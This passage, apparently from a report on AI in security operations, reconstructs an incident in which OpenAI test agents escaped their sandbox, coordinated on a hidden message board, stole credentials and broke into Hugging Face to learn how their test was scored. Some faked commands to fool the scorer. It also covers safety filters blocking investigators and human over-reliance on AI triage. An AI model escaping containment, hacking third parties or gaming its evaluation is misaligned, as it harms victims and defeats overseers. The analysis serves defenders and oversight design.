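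OpenAI and two outside organisations have since published detailed reports based on OpenAI's internal records, so readers can check what Hugging Face got right in its investigation and what it couldn't have known.

### The attack in outline

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified security flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but some reached it through Artifactory, the server that supplied them with software packages. They took over a cloud machine rented by someone else and used it as a base.

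On Saturday, July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return their own passwords and other secrets. About eleven hours later, agents used a second flaw to run commands on those servers. The agents then used stolen credentials to move through the company's internal systems.

### Noticing the attack

Hugging Face uses a language model to triage its security data. The company says that correlating the resulting signals revealed the intrusion. So AI triage caught a real attack on a live system, which no benchmark can show.

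Hugging Face doesn't seem to have caught the intrusion early. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first theft of secrets to 04:38 UTC on Saturday. The agents' last recorded action came almost 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that nobody recognised it before about Monday.

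Hugging Face's later technical report helps explain the delay. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze, several security tools, including the SIEM, produced signals during the attack. But the alerts were rated too low in severity, and nothing connected them while the attack was under way. The correlation that Hugging Face credits apparently came after most of the damage.

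The July 16 disclosure leaves unclear whether the model underrated the early signals or flagged them and no person looked. As one of its fixes, the company now pages a responder within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week, which suggests the second explanation is at least partly right. If people weren't looking at alerts on a Saturday, a more accurate model would not have helped much.

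### Investigating it in hours

Hugging Face then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

That is plausible, since a person who spent one minute on each of 17,000 actions would need 283 hours, or about seven working weeks. But Hugging Face didn't time a human team on the same log, and it doesn't say how much of the AI's work people checked.

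Part of the work was decoding the attacking agents' traffic. The agents had compressed and encrypted much of it and cut it into pieces, so the stolen secrets weren't readable in the logs. By noze's account, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets, and reproducing the attacker's encryption key revealed the rest. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials that the plain search found, the attacker could have kept using the others.

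Hugging Face also had the agents' own logs, an advantage few victims get. It retrieved them from the outside machine while stopping the intrusion, recovered the agents' actions from them, and matched those actions with records from its own systems. The company published its full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the reconstruction's summary, which describes about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters between July 9 and July 13.

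The 17,000 events in the first disclosure were probably the same material. If so, the AI started with a list of the attacker's commands and had to interpret them. It didn't have to find a few malicious events among a huge number of harmless ones, the task models did worst at in tests. Dana's SOC would have no such list, so it shouldn't expect to investigate her case as quickly.

### Why hosted models refused to help

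Hugging Face first tried commercial models hosted by their providers. It had to send them many real attack commands and malicious programs, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. A request to explain an exploit contains the exploit no matter who sends it, so a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

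The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so no provider could block the team's requests. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including any stolen credentials that still worked, inside Hugging Face.

Even investigators working at OpenAI's offices had this problem. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research the risks of advanced AI (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI's filters for hacking-related requests hindered their work until the company gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters.

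OpenAI could do that because it knew who they were. Other defenders can try to get approval in advance. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, two programmes through which the companies control who can use their most capable models for security work. Approval could prevent some refusals, but the SOC would still have to send its data to another company.

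Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run in-house before an incident, though it says this isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The advice is sound, but the company published no comparison of GLM-5.2 with the models that refused, so outsiders don't know whether the switch reduced accuracy. A SOC should also test its chosen model on real attack material. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns defenders not to assume their response tools will work on such material.

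### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

On July 16, Hugging Face could describe how the attack worked but not who was behind it. It thought the agents' software was built on a tool for security research, which was a good clue. It suggested that the model was either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. Neither suggestion was right, because most of the agents used an unreleased OpenAI research model and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards turned off.

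OpenAI didn't suspect itself at first. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It found the connection three days later, while investigating what looked like a separate problem:

1. On July 19, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run.
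2. They found that an earlier run had used a file on an outside storage service. The file led them to an account there where agents had been keeping stolen data and attack tools.
3. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and contacted the company so that it could replace them.
4. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account.

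The overlap in credentials wasn't conclusive, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where other attackers could have found them too. OpenAI says only that the overlap made a connection possible. The storage account and the server name were much stronger evidence, because an unrelated attacker would be very unlikely to use both. An outsider who had broken into OpenAI might have left the same traces, but OpenAI could check this against its records of what its agents had done.

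Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. If its responders had deleted the files without telling anyone, the two companies might have taken much longer to make the connection.

OpenAI doesn't credit a model with making this connection, so the case provides little evidence about whether AI can name an attacker. Anyone with both sets of records could have found the shared account name with a text search, but each company had only its own records, and even an excellent AI analyst in a SOC would have had the same problem.

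Naming OpenAI also doesn't settle who is legally or morally responsible. OpenAI says it did not intend the attack. Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and adds that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would be an international crisis. The logs can show which agents ran which commands, but not how much blame a company deserves for failing to contain those agents.

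### What the first account had missed

Hugging Face's description changed between July 16 and July 27. The reports that OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues published in August added much more.

| Question | Hugging Face, July 16 | Hugging Face, July 27 | August reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacked? | Agents using an unknown model | An OpenAI agent | About 700 agents using two OpenAI models |
| When did it start? | Over a weekend | July 9 | July 8, after related activity since spring |
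| What was the first way in? | A flaw that let a dataset run code | A flaw that exposed local files | The same flaw, after agents found exposed user credentials |
| What was the aim? | Not stated | To steal the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, according to Wijk and colleagues |

Hugging Face had recognised that it faced a large automated operation using what it called "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", but it couldn't see how the agents were organised. About 1,200 of them had found one another on an improvised message board inside Artifactory, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face. They shared stolen credentials and working exploits on the board, so shutting out one agent wouldn't have stopped the others.

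OpenAI also found earlier activity on Hugging Face's website. On May 13, an agent in a training run used someone's exposed credential to search the site for a missing file. On May 26, agents found six more exposed credentials, used them to create a repository, and set up a relay on Hugging Face to reach other websites. OpenAI has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July intrusion, so Hugging Face's investigators were not wrong to omit it. But Hugging Face had missed a warning that agents were misusing its users' accounts.

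On July 16, Hugging Face described both entry points as ways to run code. According to the July 27 summary, however, the first only returned the contents of files on the server. A firm that responded to the first description by blocking untrusted code would have left that route open.

The reports also identify different root causes. In Hugging Face's systems, noze points to a shared account that a setup mistake had given full control over several groups of servers. Correcting the mistake would have limited the damage but not kept the agents out. At OpenAI, the agents had a reason to cheat because no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Hugging Face couldn't have found this cause in its own logs.

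The aim of the attack is still in dispute. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the solutions to the test, which made sense because they had copied datasets that contained some. OpenAI describes the attack in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and chains of thought (the text that a model writes while working through a problem) and concluded instead that the agents were looking for details of the scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the code that proves a task is solved, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they got it.

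That explanation has better evidence because it draws on what the agents wrote at the time. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented the check that worried the agents, and that they could have passed with the codes they already had. Nobody could have learned this from a list of commands, even with an accurate timeline.

### What people did

Hugging Face's staff cut off the attacker's access, closed both entry points, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced stolen credentials. They also hired outside forensic specialists, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and told the public. The company credits AI with detecting and analysing the attack, but not with any of these decisions.

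People at OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents two weeks earlier. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

Artifactory became unavailable on July 4. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and fixed the flaws they had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

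Detection worked on June 27, and the responders understood much of the cause, but they made the wrong decision. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Requiring human approval would not have helped, because people considered the case and chose to let it continue.

OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI to monitor agents' chains of thought. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI built the system after learning what these agents had done, and it doesn't report how many harmless runs the system flags.

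### How much one case can show

The case is good evidence that an AI model that a company runs itself can do useful forensic work in a real emergency. It doesn't show how often the AI is right, because Hugging Face hasn't published an error rate for its triage or investigation. Readers don't know how many harmless events the triage flagged that month, or how many of the AI's findings people had to correct. Companies also have more reason to publicise investigations that went well, and they can't report an intrusion that their AI never noticed.

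The August reports support much of Hugging Face's account, including the two ways in and the compromise of its internal systems. But they don't assess how well Hugging Face's AI performed. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, and noze points out that the July 27 reconstruction came from the victim and had no independent forensic confirmation.

Wijk and colleagues' own experience is the best available evidence of what may have gone wrong. They faced a similar problem, with about 1,300 mostly very long transcripts of agents' work to analyze and six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free.

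Those agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, one attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

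Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say people couldn't have done the investigation in six days without AI. Both points probably apply to Hugging Face's investigation too, although it used a different model and a different kind of log.

Logs from the attacker's side can also be false. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The examples were small experiments in which the agents tried to fool the test's scorer, not human investigators. There is no sign that anyone altered the logs that Hugging Face recovered from the outside machine. Checking those logs against Hugging Face's own records was still a sensible precaution, but it could confirm only actions that had reached the company's systems.

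An independent team could test the AI's original findings against OpenAI's records by counting the actions that the AI missed, misdated or invented. The team would first have to settle some disagreements between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts. For example, according to noze's summary of Hugging Face's report, agents were running commands with full control of the outside machine at 04:01 UTC on July 9, while OpenAI's first confirmed instance is at 11:34. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst AI incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such a review could cover the victim's AI analysis as well as the attacking agents' behaviour.

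## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion spent six days on that single case and still took some time to notice their AI agents' mistakes. A SOC analyst who reviews an AI analyst's verdict may have only a few minutes. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. People with this bias accept a machine's wrong advice and overlook problems it did not flag.

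### Better results on average

AI assistance seems to help on average. For *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 people with SOC or incident-response experience to use either Dropzone AI, a commercial AI analyst, or conventional tools from Amazon and Microsoft. Everyone investigated the same two simulated alerts, one about access to a cloud storage bucket and one about failed logins, and decided whether each case required further action.

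The Dropzone group was 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97% of that group judged the first alert correctly, compared with 68% of the unaided group. On the second alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. The alliance advertises the Dropzone group as "22–29% more accurate", but the differences are in percentage points. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports 86% and 81% for the unaided group, which would reduce the differences to 11 and 4 points. The alliance's figures match its advertised claim, so they are probably correct.

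Dropzone had an interest in the result. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says that the company is a corporate member that supported the project but had no influence on its content, and that the alliance's own staff analysed the data. Dropzone AI (2025) called the study independent but also said it was released "in partnership with" the alliance.

A bigger limitation is that these averages don't show what people do when the AI is wrong. If Dropzone's findings were correct on both alerts, an analyst who copied them without checking would have got full marks. Both alerts had also passed initial triage, according to Dropzone AI, so nobody had to notice an attack that the software had dismissed.

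Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, even though the unaided analysts were wrong about a third of the time. This suggests that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Virtualization Review takes the similar ratings as a sign that the AI group didn't rely too much on the software, but they are weaker evidence for that.

### When the AI is wrong

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this directly. Bono works at Microsoft, and the experiment used Microsoft's own agent, which sorts emails that employees report as suspicious. 167 outside security analysts each judged 25 real emails and were paid partly based on speed and accuracy. One group of 52 worked without AI. Another group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had classified as malicious at the front of the queue.

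The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue had one malicious email marked "harmless" and one harmless email marked "malicious". Each false verdict came with a plausible explanation.

| Agent's verdict | Truth | Analysts wrong, with agent | Analysts wrong, without agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
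| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 46% | 17% |

When the agent raised a false alarm, analysts who saw its verdict did about as badly as those who didn't. But when it cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw the verdict missed the attack nearly three times as often as those who didn't.

Their trust was partly reasonable. Bono had told them that 95% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues, so it made sense to spend less effort on those emails. But a SOC needs reviewers to find the 5% that are wrong.

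The size of the effect is uncertain. Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email, so the comparison is based on about 26 misses in one group and 9 in the other. The order of the emails may also have contributed to the difference, because analysts with the agent reached the wrongly cleared email only after the five flagged ones, while unaided analysts saw the emails in random order.

Bono concludes that people shouldn't review the emails the agent clears, because they mostly agree with the agent. Microsoft's product already closes those emails automatically. With this rule, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and Bono attributes 83% of that gain to the rule. But analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught 54% of the attacks it had wrongly cleared, all of which they would have missed without review.

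Experiments outside security also find automation bias, and suggest that expertise reduces but does not eliminate it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors given a wrong AI label were wrong 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for lay participants. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public.

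### In a working SOC

Bono's analysts worked for about an hour, but habits take months to form. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university's SOC. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built the Companion, an AI analyst that gathers evidence and drafts a report. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real tickets between April and July 2026.

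They filed most of the Companion's drafts nearly unchanged. The median similarity between the draft and the final report was 96.7%, on a scale where even a report written from scratch scores about 50%. On 91 of the tickets, they never asked it a follow-up question or corrected it in conversation.

They did, however, delete the Companion's recommended action on 34 tickets. The Companion also called 40 alerts uncertain, and they closed 26 of these as benign, often because they knew the network better. For example, 15 of those alerts came from a kind of network tunnel that looks suspicious but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices.

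Nearly all of these corrections made the response milder. The analysts never added an action that the Companion hadn't proposed. They raised its verdict on only two tickets, both of which it had marked uncertain. Judging from the published counts, they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, but nobody reinvestigated the tickets independently, so the study can't show whether the Companion and the analysts missed the same attacks.

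One analyst caught the Companion inventing a web domain, but only by asking where the domain had come from. In the draft, the invented domain looked just like a real finding. Banstola and colleagues take this as evidence that the analysts stayed vigilant. That is fair for this case, but we can't tell from the errors people caught how many they missed.

### Why review weakens

The most obvious problem is the number of alerts. Bono's analysts took about two minutes per email. (The paper labels its times as seconds, but they only add up as minutes.) At that pace, reviewing N-able's 2,490 daily alerts would take about 83 hours of work a day.

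The AI's mistakes are also likely to be much rarer in a SOC than in Bono's experiment, where one in 20 cleared emails was malicious. If one in 1,000 closed alerts were a missed attack, a reviewer who checked 240 a day would see one about every four days and would be right to agree with the AI on all the others.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations. The practitioners generally rated over-reliance highest among five risks from language models. One manager expected it to develop gradually. After good results, people would skip one review because it was easier, then keep skipping them. A few practitioners admitted that they didn't always check a model's output.

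Fluent explanations make mistakes harder to notice. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 58 non-experts judged emails or network traffic with and without a language model. The model improved their results overall, but they tended to accept its confident answers whether right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone.

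Banstola and colleagues made checking easier by attaching screenshots of the web pages and log searches that the Companion had used. The model could produce only text, so it couldn't fake the screenshots. Analysts used the Companion on three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 afterwards.

But a screenshot can show that a search result is real without showing that it is relevant. One alert mentioned a known malicious file as background. The Companion looked the file up and reported it as though it were on the affected machine. A screenshot of that search would have been genuine. The analyst rejected the verdict, and the draft included a warning sign: it said that no matching activity had turned up on the machine.

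Reviewers have a harder time noticing evidence that the AI never looked for, such as the file server's logs in Dana's case. Banstola and colleagues cite a study of 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't easily tell that details are missing.

Future reviewers may also be less skilled. Junior analysts learn to judge alerts by investigating them, and AI is taking over the routine cases they would practise on. One analyst interviewed by Thurner and colleagues compared this to losing the ability to read a paper map. In the university SOC, one analyst was saying "I don't work tickets without the Companion" within about three months.

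These comments show dependence, but nobody measured a loss of skill. Tariq and colleagues found a learning effect when people worked alone after using the AI, but the sessions lasted an hour or less and each person judged only a few examples, so the result can't show what happens after years of use. *Trusting the Tool* cites other research in which fluent help gave people a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning. The effect on skill probably depends a lot on how a SOC uses the AI. A security chief told Thurner and colleagues that new employees learned much faster with an AI system that generated training exercises, which is very different from having AI do their work.

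### Tired analysts also miss attacks

People working alone also make many mistakes. Bono's unaided analysts missed about a fifth of the malicious emails and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. In the Cloud Security Alliance study, the unaided group's investigations were 29% less complete on the second alert than on the first, compared with 16% for the Dropzone group. The Cloud Security Alliance attributes the decline to fatigue, but the second alert could also have been harder, and the analysts handled only two alerts, far fewer than in a full shift.

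Bono's figures allow a rough estimate of how good the AI must be for reviewers to catch more attacks with it than without it. Let r be the share of malicious emails that the agent flags. Then the shares that analysts catch are:

with the agent = 0.88r + 0.54(1 − r)

without the agent = 0.82r + 0.83(1 − r)

Analysts would catch as many attacks with the agent as without it if the agent flagged about 83% of attacks (r ≈ 0.83). Below that rate, its false reassurance would make them miss more attacks than its correct alarms would help them catch. Microsoft's internal measurements show that the agent flags about 80% of attacks, and at that rate analysts would catch 81% with it and 82% without it. The benefit would then be mostly fewer false alarms.

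This is a rough estimate because the improvement from correct alarms (82% to 88%) was small enough to be due to chance. The threshold would also be lower for a SOC with exhausted analysts, who would miss more attacks on their own.

### What random checks can show

The simplest way to monitor an AI analyst is to recheck a random sample of its closed alerts. This works well for estimating how often the analyst makes common errors, but badly for finding rare ones.

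Suppose 10 missed attacks lie among 10,000 closed alerts, and people recheck 300 alerts (3%) chosen at random. Each missed attack has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that all ten are left out is about 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or 74%, so the sample has only a 26% chance of including at least one.

The reviewer then has to recognise the error. The table's last column assumes reviewers see the AI's verdict and catch 54% of its missed attacks, as in Bono's experiment.

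| Alerts rechecked | Chance that the sample contains a missed attack | Chance that reviewers find one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 43% |
| 2,600 | 95% | 78% |

Finding no errors is also weak evidence that few exist. If 1% of closed alerts were missed attacks, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup>). Even if reviewers recognise every attack they see, a clean sample of that size shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean about 100 missed attacks in 10,000 alerts.

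### Better ways to check

Real attacks are rare, so a SOC can stage its own to measure how often its AI analyst misses them. If it stages 100 and the AI closes 8 of the resulting alerts, the miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 4% and 15%. The SOC can then mix those 8 cases into the reviewers' normal queue to measure how many they catch, much as Bono did with emails. However, staged attacks cover only methods the SOC has thought of. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that models can't detect advanced groups that use tools nobody has seen before. Staging attacks also doesn't reveal the real ones that the AI has already missed.

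To find those, a second investigator has to start again from the original alert without seeing the first report. This is the best protection against selective evidence, because the second investigator chooses which logs to search. People could do this for only a small share of alerts, but AI could do it for all of them. SherAgent costs about $0.10 per investigation, so repeating 10,000 would cost roughly $1,000. People could then examine the cases where the two results differ, although some of those would be new false alarms.

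The benefit of a second investigator depends on whether the two make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%. If the second also misses half of the attacks that the first missed, together they miss 5%. A different model with access to other data would probably help more than a second copy of the same model. The second model also shouldn't see the first one's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether models that look for software flaws rely too much on another tool's assurances, as people do.

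Human reviewers can also form their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance. Judging first may not take much longer, at least for emails. Bono's analysts needed about 57 minutes for their queue without the agent and 50 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The software should still show the verdict afterwards, because the agent's correct verdicts helped analysts a lot with harmless emails. But if the AI also collected the evidence, hiding its verdict won't show reviewers what evidence it left out.

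A less demanding option is to show reviewers reasons why the AI might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance compared with the usual supporting explanations. There is little evidence on whether this works in a SOC, and *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how such signals affect analysts' decisions.

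The awareness training that some practitioners suggest may not be enough if it gives people only a little knowledge of AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, in which people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, and levelled off only among the most knowledgeable.

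Reviewers with little time can start with the cases the AI marks as uncertain. Suppose it marks 500 of the 10,000 closed alerts as uncertain, including 6 of the 10 missed attacks. Reviewing those 500 could find all six, while a random 500 would contain an average of 0.5 missed attacks. The university analysts' knowledge of their own network was also especially useful on uncertain cases.

Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed would rather the AI raise too many alarms than too few. That fits Bono's finding that false reassurance misled analysts much more than false alarms did. But more alarms give reviewers more work, and they already miss things partly because they have too much to review.

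The AI confidently closed the other four attacks, so a SOC would still need reviewers to reinvestigate some of the cases the AI was confident about, without seeing its verdicts, to find them.

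## Which decisions can be delegated

Reviewers can't check everything an AI analyst does, so a SOC has to choose which actions the system may take without prior human review. To help make that choice, it can use a simple calculation to compare the harm from a mistaken action with the harm from waiting.

### When acting beats waiting

Suppose an AI analyst estimates a probability p that an attack is real, and it can either act now or wait for a person. Let C be the cost of acting when there is no attack, and D the extra damage from waiting when there is one. On average:

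cost of acting = (1 − p) × C

cost of waiting = p × D

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than pD. Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + D), so the system should act when:

p > C / (C + D)

| Action | C, cost of acting wrongly | D, cost of waiting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $200 | $20,000 | about 1% |
| Stop a production database | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | about 33% |
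| Publicly name a state | $10,000,000 | $1,000 | 99.99% |

The sums are invented. Isolating a laptop interrupts an employee's work, while leaving it to a real intruder could do a hundred times as much harm, so even a small chance of an attack justifies isolating it. Stopping the database that a business runs on does serious harm whether or not there is an attack, so the AI analyst needs much better evidence. The sums for naming a state are the most arbitrary, since nobody can put a figure on the harm of falsely accusing a government. But waiting a month to publish the name would rarely make the damage worse, so D is close to zero and the threshold is close to 100%.

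D includes only the harm that the action would prevent. Isolating Dana's laptop wouldn't stop her intruder, so D would be zero, and even complete certainty about the attack wouldn't justify the isolation.

D also depends on the length of the wait. Suppose the $1,000,000 of damage to the database builds up evenly over an hour. If a person can decide within five minutes, waiting costs only about $83,000, and the threshold rises from 33% to 86%. A company can therefore leave more decisions to people if it pays someone to respond quickly at night.

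Many SOCs are much slower than that. In the survey reported in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), alerts waited an average of 55 minutes, with a median of 23, before an analyst picked them up. For 64% of respondents, the investigation then took 30 minutes or more on average. Kohgadai compares that investigation time with a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine to others. The SOC may have even less time than this if the alert comes after the intruder gets in.

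### What the rule assumes

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and tests of language models have often found them overconfident. Suppose the AI analyst reports a 40% chance that somebody is attacking the database, but such reports are right only 20% of the time. Stopping the database then costs $400,000 on average and waiting costs $200,000, so the system stops the database when it should wait. The same mistake about a laptop would be harmless, because 20% is still far above 1%. Accurate estimates therefore matter more when the action is expensive. An attacker could also raise or lower the estimate by planting text in the logs.

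The company also has to know its costs. If a particular laptop controls a machine in a factory, isolating it by mistake might cost $2,000 instead of $200, which raises the threshold to 9%. In a hospital, a mistake could also harm patients, which is hard to express as a sum of money. A SOC therefore needs a list of machines and accounts that its usual cost estimates don't fit.

The most dangerous assumption is that the harm from one mistake doesn't depend on how many others are made. In the earlier example with GPT-5's false positive rate, an AI analyst flagged 837 items, and 10 of them were real attacks. That means 1.2% of the flags were correct, which is just above the threshold, so if each item concerned a different laptop, the analyst would isolate all 837 under the rule. Isolating the 827 laptops flagged by mistake would cost about $165,000, and stopping the ten attacks would save $200,000.

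But this counts the last mistake as no more harmful than the first. If hundreds of people were locked out at once, the helpdesk would fall behind and the firm might have to stop work. Errors also tend to come in batches, because an AI analyst that mistakes a new backup program for malware may do so on every machine that runs it. A SOC can limit the damage by requiring a person's approval after a set number of isolations, such as ten an hour. This limit would also slow the response to a real worm, so whoever is on call needs to be able to lift it quickly.

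### Eight decisions

Approval and supervision both involve people while a case is open, whereas under later audit people only check some of the work after it is finished.

| Decision | Can the SOC undo it? | Oversight that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Little to undo if the AI can only read | Audit |
| Closing an alert | Only if somebody looks again | Audit, or approval for serious alerts |
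| Reversible containment | Yes, apart from lost work | Supervision |
| Irreversible changes | No | Approval |
| Declaring the root cause fixed | Only if somebody doubts it | Approval |
| Sharing indicators | Partly, by sending a correction | Supervision or approval |
| Naming a group | Easily inside the SOC, hardly in public | Approval before anyone relies on it |
| Notifying regulators or the public | No, though a correction can follow | Approval |

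### Gathering evidence and closing alerts

An AI analyst that only reads logs can do little direct harm, and having people approve every query would use up most of the time it saves. It can still miss an important log or send confidential records to an outside model provider. It could also warn the intruder, for example by uploading a malicious file to a public scanning service that the intruder is watching. Sending anything outside the company should therefore be a separate decision with its own rules.

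In IT-Online, Slankamenac recommends setting such limits in the system's permissions. He says a model will probably obey an instruction not to disable a privileged account, but if the limit matters, the model shouldn't be able to disable one without approval. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that agents have no write access to logs. If an agent asks to delete logs, a person should have to approve the request first.

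Closing an alert is a decision not to act, so a SOC can use similar arithmetic to decide when a person should check the alert first. If a 15-minute check costs $15 and a missed attack costs $20,000, the check pays for itself whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.075%, or about one in 1,300. That assumes the reviewer always recognises the attack. If reviewers catch only 54% of the attacks that the AI wrongly cleared, as in Bono's experiment, the threshold rises to about one in 720.

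Few SOCs could show that their AI's closed alerts are that safe. But an alert that the AI doesn't close may go unread. In Kohgadai's survey, the average organisation left about 28% of its alerts uninvestigated, and 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored later turned out to matter. AI investigation with a later audit is probably an improvement for alerts that nobody would otherwise read. A person should still agree before the AI closes an alert about a critical system, because a missed attack there would do much more harm. The audit should include alerts that the detectors rated as minor, since Hugging Face's tools rated the early signs of its intrusion too low.

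### Containing an attack and repairing the damage

Reversible containment includes isolating a laptop, suspending an ordinary account and blocking a domain. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), advises companies to limit autonomous actions to those that are narrow, reversible and approved in advance. Supervision works well for these actions if someone knows about them, so the system should alert the analyst on duty and the affected employee, who may know at once that the action was a mistake. The helpdesk then has to verify who is calling, because an intruder locked out of the account could phone and claim to be the employee.

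Locking an administrator's account needs human approval, even though a security operations center (SOC) can restore it as easily as any other account, because an intruder could plant evidence to get administrators locked out.

Irreversible changes include wiping a computer, deleting files and returning a database to an earlier state. A mistaken wipe could destroy the only copy of somebody's work and the evidence of how the intruder got in. The Australian Signals Directorate wants human approval for system restorations and data rollbacks. The AI analyst can prepare the change while it waits for approval. Sometimes it can also make the change easier to undo, for instance by copying the disk before a wipe.

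Stopping a production database also needs approval, because the company can restart it but can't recover the lost business. The cost rule would let an AI analyst stop the database alone if it estimated a 40% chance of an attack, while the agencies' joint guidance recommends that a person approve every high-impact action. The agencies' advice is safer for now, because a company can seldom show that its AI's probability estimates are accurate. These decisions are also rare enough for a person to consider each one. If nobody can respond quickly at night, the company could approve a narrow exception in advance, such as stopping the database when software detects rapid encryption of its files.

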